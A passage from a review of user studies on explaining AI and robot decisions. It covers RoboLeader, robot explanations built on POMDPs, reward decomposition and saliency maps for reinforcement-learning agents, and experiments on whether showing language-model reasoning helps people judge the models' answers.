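| Wrong suggestions accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Approximate d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Approximate d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

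In the first experiment, adding the reason greatly reduced complacency (p = 0.001) and did not significantly increase the rejection of good advice. One plausible explanation is that the reason gave people something to check. Someone who knows that RoboLeader is avoiding a roadside bomb can look for the commander's latest message about it.

Adding the age of the report undid much of this benefit (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would make people more complacent, and they blame ambiguity in particular. A four-hour-old report may or may not still be true, and people who couldn't tell seem to have deferred to the agent. Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people, but overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between versions, and people who were shown the age felt, if anything, less time pressure and frustration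 than those shown only the reason. The experiment can't confirm the ambiguity explanation either, since no version told people how to use the age.

The most effective version of RoboLeader, which gave only the reason, scored lowest for trust and usability. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, it averaged 54, compared with 59 for the version that gave no reason and 62 for the version that gave both the reason and the age of the information. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was significant. Its usability score was significantly lower than both of the others. Wright and colleagues suggest that this version made people more critical of the agent.

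In the second experiment, the three versions did not differ significantly in complacency. Wright and colleagues conclude that when people know more about their surroundings, personal differences matter more than access to the agent's reasoning. People with a smaller working memory, for example, accepted more wrong suggestions. This experiment also left less room for improvement, because people who saw only the notice accepted just 17% of the wrong suggestions. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

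With the extra route information, wrong acceptances with the notice alone fell from 54% to 17%, but people also rejected 31% of the right suggestions, up from 7%, so d′ barely changed. They were more suspicious of RoboLeader but not much better at telling when it was wrong. These figures come from separate experiments, and the second map gave people more conflicting information to weigh, so the tasks may not have been equally hard.

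### Explanations from a probabilistic planner

RoboLeader's reasons included hazards but not how likely they were. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill automatically generated explanations from a simulated robot's planner, which uses probabilities. The robot scouts buildings and advises a human teammate whether to put on protective gear before entering.

Its planner solves a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a model of how to choose actions when part of the situation is hidden. The model contains the possible situations, the available actions and their likely effects, the sensor readings to expect in each situation, and a reward for each outcome. After each reading, the planner updates its probabilities. When the hidden situation stays the same, the rule is:

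b′(s) = P(o | s) b(s) ÷ Σₓ P(o | x) b(x)

Here b(s) is the probability of situation s before the reading o, and b′(s) is the probability afterwards. The sum covers every possible situation x.

Suppose the planner starts with a one-in-three chance that a café contains gunmen. The robot's camera misses gunmen 30% of the time but never reports any who aren't there. If the camera detects none, the probability that gunmen are present falls to (0.3 × 1/3) ÷ (0.3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3), or about 13%.

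The planner then compares the expected rewards. Putting on protective gear takes time, but going in without it is fatal if there are gunmen. At a risk of 13%, calling the café safe is worthwhile only if a death is less than about eight times as bad as the delay.

Sentence templates can turn any part of this calculation into an explanation. The robot might give its confidence that the café is safe, list what each sensor detected, or state how often its camera misses gunmen. All of these explanations can be sound, but they give the teammate different information.

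The researchers tested two kinds of explanation in an online game and analyzed data from 140 people. Each person carried out three missions with one robot, which either was always right or had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. For each building, the robot gave either its verdict alone or its verdict with a confidence percentage or its sensor readings.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
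|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot with faulty camera** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| **Robot that was always right** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Successful missions | 77% | 95% | 92% |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Both kinds of explanation produced large, significant gains when the robot was faulty, but neither made a significant difference to any of these measures when the robot was perfect, because people could then do well by following every recommendation.

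The explanations worked because they gave teammates information about when the robot was wrong. When its camera missed a gunman, its other sensors sometimes disagreed with the camera, which lowered the robot's confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that a teammate could learn a simple rule, such as ignoring any verdict below 75% confidence. There was no such obvious rule for using the age of RoboLeader's reports. A confidence percentage would also be much less useful if the robot were as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

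Better decisions did not necessarily mean better understanding. People who saw only the confidence percentage said they understood the robot's decisions about as well as people who saw the sensor readings, but the researchers didn't test understanding directly. The percentage couldn't show that the camera was broken, so people who saw only the percentage would not have known what to repair. Kulesza and colleagues also did not find that a confidence percentage improved people's mental models of the music recommender, and only two participants mentioned it.

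Both explanations also raised trust in the faulty robot almost to that in the perfect one. Wang and colleagues think this may be reasonable, because a robot that helps people notice its mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. Still, no one could have identified the faulty robot from the trust ratings alone.

### Passengers who hear a car's mistakes

An explanation can also expose errors that don't affect what the agent does. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford studied how this affects passengers. They gave 39 people virtual-reality rides in a simulated self-driving car that announced what it detected and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes.

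To produce the announcements, a decision-tree model predicts the car's action. The program traces the path through the tree that led to the prediction, keeps the most important features and fits them into a sentence, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". If the prediction is wrong, the program instead uses a set of rules to write the sentence from the simulator's data. The announcements therefore reflect the car's actual decisions less directly than ABOD3, in which the planner itself reports what it is doing. The researchers also edited the sentences to control how many errors passengers heard.

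Each participant took three rides of about four minutes, in varying order. On one ride, the announcements were vague, using words such as "vehicle" and "road user". On the other two, they were specific but included errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had errors in 1 of 22 announcements, and the other had errors in 12 of 24. The car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

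| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Felt anxious | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Specific announcements did not make people more anxious than vague ones when errors were rare, but the specific ride with frequent errors made them more anxious than either of the other rides. People also felt more like taking over on that ride than on the vague one, but the urge to take over did not differ significantly between the two specific rides.

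Omeiza and colleagues found no significant evidence for their hypothesis that vague announcements would make people feel safer by hiding mistakes. The vague wording could still give a false impression of competence. "Vehicle ahead" is true even if the car has misclassified a van as a bus, and one passenger said the general terms made the car seem to understand its surroundings better.

It is unclear whether the extra anxiety was warranted. The errors were harmless on these rides, but a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists might misjudge how they will move in heavier traffic. Passengers couldn't take control and had no outputs to accept or reject, so the study measured how they felt, not how well they judged the car. It also had no ride without announcements for comparison, so it can't show whether the announcements made passengers calmer or more anxious.

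## Explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning

Engineers wrote the R5 robot's drives by hand, so its display only had to show them. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have no hand-written drives to show. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it might meet. The policy is usually stored in a neural network, where people can't read it.

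### Why a learned policy has no readable plan

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play a simple strategy game in which it controls a tank and repeatedly chooses which of four objects to attack. Even for this small task, each of the agent's networks had more than 700,000 weights, and no single weight represents a rule such as "attack forts before tanks".

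Like many others, the agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the same policy, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it computes Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest value, rather than following a stored sequence of moves. If Q is 35 for attacking and 5 for retreating, it attacks. A user who sees these two values can tell how strongly the agent favours attacking, but not why.

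### Reward decomposition

One way to recover a reason is to split the score. Before training, the designers sort rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose there are two types, damage dealt and damage taken.

| | Damage dealt | Damage taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +60 | −25 | +35 |
| Retreat | +10 | −5 | +5 |
| Difference | +50 | −20 | +30 |

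The interface draws each estimate as a bar. A viewer can see that the agent attacks because it expects to lose 20 more points to damage by attacking than by retreating, but to gain 50 more. They can also work out that it would retreat if it expected to lose more than 55 points by attacking. An agent that expected to gain 35 points by attacking and take no damage would have the same total for a different reason.

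After each action, the agent updates every part separately:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.9. If an attack earns 20 points for damage dealt and the estimate for the next step is 50, the target is 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65. A current estimate of 60 then moves a tenth of the way to the target, to 60.5.

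The bars are faithful in that they show the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tools that use them to compare the agent's action with one the user proposes. But the bars don't show what led the network to predict 60.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which inputs an estimate depends on. In Anderson and colleagues' version, a program changes one property of one object, for example by making a large fort small, and runs the network again. The saliency of that property is the absolute change in the estimate, and the map shows larger changes in brighter colours.

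Suppose shrinking the fort lowers the estimate for damage dealt from 60 to 35, while changing its health by 30% moves the estimate by only 5. The fort will be much brighter on the map for size than on the map for health. It would be just as bright on the size map if shrinking it had raised the estimate to 85, so the viewer learns that size matters, but not whether the agent seeks out large forts or avoids them.

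### Predicting the tank's moves

Anderson and colleagues tested both displays on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied AI or were majoring in computer science. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack. They saw the tank's choice and any explanation only after clicking, so an explanation could help only with later predictions.

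Afterwards, everyone described how the agent worked. The researchers marked the descriptions against four main ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where describing all four ideas earned 100.

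People shown only reward bars or only saliency maps did not do significantly better than people given no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.01), but the advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.09).

The bars also revealed a flaw that wasn't visible in the agent's moves. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its own side. Its estimates still included the penalty for those hits after the random moves had stopped, even though the trained agent seemed never to attack its own side when it had an alternative. Eight people described this flaw, all of whom had seen the bars. More than 50 others who saw the bars didn't mention it.

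On a standard questionnaire about cognitive load (the mental effort that a task and its display demand), people with reward bars reported more mental demand than people with saliency maps alone (p = 0.007). People with both displays reported more time pressure than the separate effects of the two would predict (p = 0.015). But they also had four times as many rows of saliency maps to look at as the saliency group, so the extra pressure may have come from the amount of information rather than the combination.

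Predictions depended heavily on the situation:

| Situation | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly obvious choices | 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation were right |
| Choices where more information seemed to hurt | 6, 9, 11 | People with both displays did worst, and people with neither did best |
| An enemy tank on the map | 3, 4, 7 | The two groups with reward bars did best |
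| A target neither the strongest nor the weakest of similar enemies | 10, 12 | No group beat random guessing (25%) |

At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One person who was shown no explanation guessed that it would, while some people who were shown both displays tried to account for everything they had seen.

The bars helped people predict what the agent would do about enemy tanks because its strategy was counterintuitive. The agent ignored these tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. None of its six reward types covered damage to tanks, so the bars probably made it easier to see that the agent had little to gain from attacking them. Of the 19 people who predicted decision 4 correctly, about 13 had seen the bars.

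The bars may also have distracted people from the game. When explaining their predictions, people who saw only the bars mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. Many tried to work out the next move by imagining what its bars would look like. Anderson and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the bars helped prediction overall. Nobody's predictions clearly improved with practice.

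### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reveal what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from a moment in the game and an explanation. The study compared four kinds of explanation, and each person tried all of them.

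| Explanation | Goals identified | Average rating of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.6 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.0 |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.5 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.2 |

Guessing would have scored 25%. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people expected to matter for a given goal differed from those that mattered to the network, so the maps consistently led people to choose the wrong goal.

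The reward forecast worked well for only one goal. In 50.5% of cases, people correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, but they were close to chance on the other three goals. Only that agent received negative rewards, so a viewer could recognise it by checking for a minus sign.

People's ratings did not reliably show what had helped them. They rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the next-action text, although their accuracy differed by 24 points. Those who felt very confident after reading the text were right 21% of the time. The video had an advantage because it showed the behaviour itself. The survey also had no condition without an explanation, so it didn't measure how much people could have worked out from the game alone.

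### Redrawing the policy as a tree, text or program

Another approach is to replace the network with a decision tree that people can read. A program records the agent's choices in many states, then fits a tree that reproduces them. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if the taxi is north of the passenger, move south".

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, used this method in PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers three kinds of question:

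- **Why this action?** It displays the conditions on the path that leads to the action.
- **Why not another action?** It finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and displays the rules for both.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It displays the three rules for the action that cover the most states.

The trees matched the agents' choices at least 99% of the time in three small tasks, but they described only what the agents chose, not how the networks computed it. Ten students rated the visual explanations easier to understand than long text explanations, which some students gave up reading. Three HIV researchers also found the interface easy to use. Neither study asked anyone to predict an agent's behaviour.

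Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, did test prediction. They avoided the problem of approximation by using a small decision tree as the policy itself, which controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They took the tree from a collection of policies that people had specified, so the experiment tested how to present a readable policy, not how to extract one from a trained network.

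The 231 participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy drove the car in both versions. Participants then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next. They repeated the task with an explanation in one of four formats, all containing the same rules: a tree, text from a template, simplified text or a program of if-else statements.

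People given the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people given the template text, and about 1.3 more than people given the simplified text. Yet people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree (p < 0.05). They rated the program the hardest format to use, although it scored higher than the simplified text on a measure that combined improvement with confidence. None of the formats significantly affected trust.

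People don't always prefer text to diagrams. PolicyExplainer's users preferred diagrams, though the text they compared them with was a set of long, rambling sentences. Preferences seem to depend on how well an explanation is written or drawn, as well as on its format. The tree and the program also had less of an advantage over the simplified text among people with little computing experience.

Seeing the car crash early on gave people a worse attitude towards the agent (p < 0.05), but didn't significantly change how useful or easy to use they found it, or how well they predicted its actions after the explanation. The effect on trust is uncertain because the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

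Because every participant received an explanation, the experiment can compare formats but can't show how much better any format was than a minimal interface. Participants also saw the same prediction tasks twice, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

The newest variation replaces the tree with a graph. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) analysed recordings of a strategy game to estimate how a change in one quantity, such as the number of barracks, affects another, such as the number of archers. Their interface draws these effects as arrows. Eight experienced players predicted what would happen next. They got 8 out of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 out of 8 when they could see the importance of each feature and look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and caution that the graph models the agent's behaviour,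 not its internal reasoning.

### Asking for clips of behaviour

All of these displays depend on a designer's choice of what to explain. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, instead let users search for examples of an agent's behaviour. Their system works as follows:

1. The developers run the agent many times and save the recordings.
2. A program labels each frame with simple facts, such as "lane 1" or "behind another car".
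3. The user chooses conditions from menus for the start of a clip, its end and what happens in between.
4. The system translates these choices into a logical formula, searches the recordings and plays up to four matching clips at a time.

For example, a user might want to see the car start in lane 1 behind another vehicle, get clear of it at some point, and finish in lane 4. The formula is:

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ F G(lane 4)

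F means "at some point", G means "from then on", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Users never see the formula, but they can use the menus to build 30,000 different queries for the highway task.

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether ordinary people could use the menus. They asked 40 people recruited online to match queries with clips and written descriptions, then excluded two who finished unusually fast. With four options per question, the remaining participants did better than chance on all six questions and scored about 90% on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

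The second study tested whether queries helped people find a fault. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken an AI course watched two clips of the fault and suggested what triggered it. Eight then tested their ideas with queries, while the other five watched clips that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important.

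| | Queries (8 people) | Selected clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for initial ideas (0–3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer (0–3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Identified the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |

The query group improved, while the group shown selected clips got worse. People with queries could look for cases that might disprove an idea, such as clips of the car above another vehicle but outside lane 2. People shown selected clips had to wait for a relevant example, and three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a broader, partly correct answer.

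The evidence is thin. The groups were tiny and started from different levels, and one of the researchers interviewed every participant. The scoring also changed. In the first stage, people could earn 2 points by including the right trigger among several ideas, but they could give only one idea in their final answer, which made a score of 2 impossible. Three of the five people with selected clips had started on 2, so this change may account for part of the group's decline.

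An interface can also answer users' queries in writing. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about a team of search-and-rescue agents more accurately when the explanation separated what was certain to happen from what was only possible. The comparison explanation described each agent individually and left out how the agents depended on one another.

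With clips, users have to work out the agent's reasons themselves, and the wording of a query can mislead them. One participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see whether the agent could get there or would crash on the way. The researcher had to explain that the system would return only runs in which the agent reached lane 1.

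## Showing a language model's reasoning text

A language model can write out its reasoning steps before it answers, and an interface can display them directly. An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs extra tools to make its reasons readable. Six experiments published in 2025 and 2026 examine what people gain from reading a language model's steps. In all six, the model answers a question or gives a verdict. None involves an agent that opens pages, buys tickets or changes files, so the findings apply to agents only by analogy.

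### Where the text comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, the answer can draw on them. Early users got these steps by adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step" to the question. Developers now train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1, to write these steps without the instruction.

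The reasoning text a user sees may be quite different from what the model wrote. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) therefore distinguishes the reasoning trace from its representation, the form in which an interface presents it. Some models with downloadable weights expose the full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seem to be summaries.

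A second model can summarize the reasoning text. Palod and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini condense DeepSeek R1's traces to under 250 words. In their calculus example, the full trace contains a derivation of a symmetry rule, doubts about whether the rule always holds, a second derivation, and final notes on how to format the answer. The summary keeps the method and the result but omits the doubts. It also introduces a small mistake by describing the whole function as symmetric, when the trace described only one part that way.

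A model organises its text differently depending on the prompt. Suppose an aquarium charges $12 per child and $20 per adult, and a teacher asks a model what 50 children and 6 adults will pay.

| Format | What the teacher might see |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | $720 |
| Step-by-step text | 50 × $12 = $600. 6 × $20 = $120. $600 + $120 = $720. |
| Summary | Worked out the cost of each group and added them: $720. |
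| Vote | Several separate solutions, with a note that all of them reached $720 |
| Plan, then execution | Plan: find the children's total, find the adults' total, add them. Then the three calculations. |
| Subproblems | What do the children pay? $600. What do the adults pay? $120. What do they pay together? $720. |
| Template | For mixed groups, multiply each number by its price and add. Then the same rule with this group's numbers. |

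Any of these can accompany a wrong answer. The experiments study how people react to the text, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Full text, a summary or only the answer

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran the largest comparison of reasoning text with a bare answer. Their 559 participants solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. They had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem and could ask it anything else. The researchers chose problems that the model got right half the time.

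One group saw only the model's answers. Another saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. A third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Average overestimate | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
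| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

People who saw the full trace solved fewer problems than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). The summary did not significantly change scores (p = 0.64). Both kinds of reasoning text raised trust.

People in every group were poor at assessing their own performance. Each group's average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by always saying "50% sure". Their estimates of their total scores correlated with their real scores at only about 0.1. On a 100-point scale, they were only five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and neither kind of reasoning text widened that gap. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that summaries would produce the most accurate self-assessments.

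The result for full traces is seriously confounded. GPT-5 wrote the answers and summaries, but its full traces aren't available, so the traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models got five of the ten problems right, but one may have written less clearly than the other. The full-trace group also had to press a button. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone avoids both problems, since both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. It supports a narrower conclusion, that a summary can raise trust without improving people's answers.

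A person who copied the model's answer every time would have scored 5, and the full-trace group scored closest to that. Fernandes and colleagues think this group relied more on the model. People's own descriptions partly support this, as 35% of those with full traces said they had used the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of those with summaries. But the total score can't show whether people accepted more of the model's wrong answers or rejected more of its right ones.

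Palod and colleagues measured the two separately. They asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, which were hard enough that most participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw the trace, the summary, or one of two explanations that another model wrote afterwards. One explanation argued that the answer was right, and the other gave reasons for and against it.

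The values of d′ (sensitivity) are rough calculations from the published percentages.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Summary | 66% | 51% | 56% | 0.4 |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.5 |

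In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong about as well as people who saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer. Summaries helped slightly with both right and wrong answers. The researchers nevertheless conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their ability to tell right answers from wrong. The first conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

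The trace and the two-sided explanation differed more in how readily people accepted answers. Trace readers accepted 65% of all answers and readers of the two-sided explanation 57%, when only half were right. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, the two-sided version looks better. Its advantage is uncertain because the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are each based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of around seven points between two groups. The two-sided explanation and the answer alone differed by that much in the share of wrong answers accepted.

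It also isn't clear why arguments against an answer help. In the calculus example the model was right, and the case against it consisted mostly of mistakes someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong and arriving at another of the listed options. Readers who saw arguments against answers accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. Extra caution alone would have made them accept fewer, though it may be part of why the arguments help.

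The benefit of reasoning text may depend on what the reader already knows. People who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 47% of the time when they saw only the answer, 57% with the summary and 59% with the full trace. People who said they knew the solution at once judged it correctly 80% of the time with the answer alone, 79% with the summary and 64% with the full trace. Few participants were that confident, so their lower accuracy with the trace could easily be noise.

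*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its 20 volunteers were asked to work out how much one member of an online community would trust another, given a diagram of who trusted whom. Everyone answered 12 questions twice, with and without a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

In this task, unlike the others, the researchers hid the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully, which left them no answer to accept or reject. The volunteers had never seen this kind of problem, and the reasoning in effect taught them a method. This helped them, but the experiment did not test whether reading the reasoning helps people catch a model's mistakes. In the researchers' main tests on this community's data, the same models matched the true rating only about two-thirds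 of the time. Because people answered each question twice, they may also have carried what they learned from one version to the other.

### Finding the faulty step

The layout of the text could make it easier or harder for a user who suspects a mistake to find it. Lim and colleagues tested six of the formats in the table of ticket prices, leaving out the summary. Fifty university students each looked for errors in one problem presented in all six formats. The researchers had planted an error in some of these versions.

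The researchers calculated localisation only from cases where a person named a faulty step. The table also shows a stricter measure, the share of all faulty texts in which people found the right step.

| Format | False alarms | Right step, when people named one | Right step, out of all faulty texts | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 58% | 6% |
| Step-by-step text | 7.7% | 95.5% | 88% | 22% |
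| Vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 65% | 0% |
| Plan, then execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 50% | 26% |
| Subproblems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 73% | 22% |
| Template | 17.4% | 52.2% | 44% | 14% |

People most often chose the plan as the most helpful format, but they found the planted error in only half of the faulty plans. Plain step-by-step text did best on both measures of how well people located the error, and it had the fewest false alarms. In every format, people reported a problem in at least 92% of the faulty texts, so the formats differed more in whether people could locate a mistake than in whether they noticed one. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan correctly identified the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for step-by-step text.

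Preferences were misleading for the subproblem format too, though less so. More people picked it than any other format as the easiest for finding where the reasoning went wrong, and they found most of the errors in it, but they also raised more false alarms than with any other format.

Lim and colleagues suggest that plans and subproblems show how an argument is organised but don't make clear which steps matter. When asked which step contributed most to the answer, people agreed with one another only weakly in every format. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.30 for step-by-step text, 0.26 for plans, 0.19 for subproblems and 0.11 for templates.

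These percentages come from small samples. Step-by-step text drew 2 false alarms and plans drew 5, in 26 trials each, a difference of three people. The gap in localisation, 21 out of 24 against 12 out of 24, is harder to attribute to chance. But it depends on only six planted errors in each of those formats, and errors can vary greatly in difficulty, as they did in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks. For questions that required facts from several documents, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template versions, so people using those two formats faced a kind of error that the others did not.

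Two other features of the design limit how far the results apply to everyday use. Participants saw six versions of the same problem, so they could spot a mistake when one version disagreed with the rest, which probably helps explain why they noticed so many. The "direct answer" came from a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, but it must have included some working, because participants could point to a faulty step in it. The experiment therefore compares ways of writing out reasoning and can't show whether any of them is better than showing no reasoning.

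Plans and subproblems were originally used to improve a model's answers. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed a format for the reader, in which the model splits its solution into steps that a person can check one at a time. Each step states its goal, the facts it relies on and its result. Clicking on a fact highlights the earlier steps it came from. If a user finds a mistake, they write a correction beside that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.

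The design seems well suited to the problems Lim and colleagues observed, and users liked it. Schröppel analysed the results of 80 people who each checked four solutions to school-level maths problems, two right and two wrong. A control group saw ordinary step-by-step text.

| | Redesigned reasoning | Ordinary step-by-step text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
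| Trust (1–7) | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one error | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong solutions they then got the model to fix | 36% | 60% |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were significant on one-sided tests (p < 0.05), which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Trust, accuracy and correction did not differ significantly. Performance tended to be better with the ordinary text, and a simple test on the number of people who recognised an error gives a p-value of about 0.06. There is no sign that the redesign helped people check the maths. Schröppel suggests that its length may have cancelled out its benefits, since repeating the context in each step takes a lot of space. The model's output was about three times as long as the ordinary version, although part of that was hidden markup.

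The type of error in reasoning text matters at least as much as the text's layout. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with its reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

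| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

People missed about 60% of the omissions and roughly a third of the other errors. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the screen, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing information themselves. In the school-trip example, the text might read "The page asks about residency, so the resident price applies." The sentence reads well even though it omits the claim that all the pupils live in the state.

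Omissions also seem to be the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine unedited reasoning from six models, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these omissions may be harmless. People often leave out obvious premises when they speak, and a participant who accepted a gap may have filled it in correctly.

The same six models also caught fewer omissions (30% to 68%) than contradictions (70% to 94%) when Park and colleagues asked them to look for the planted errors. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also led the checking model to report errors in half of the intact texts.

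### Why confidence can outrun accuracy

Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in. According to the fluency account, readers mistake the ease of following a well-written explanation for understanding the problem. Fernandes and colleagues favour this account and tested it with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measure. Their two measures were people's trust in the AI and how interesting, exciting and novel people found the interaction.

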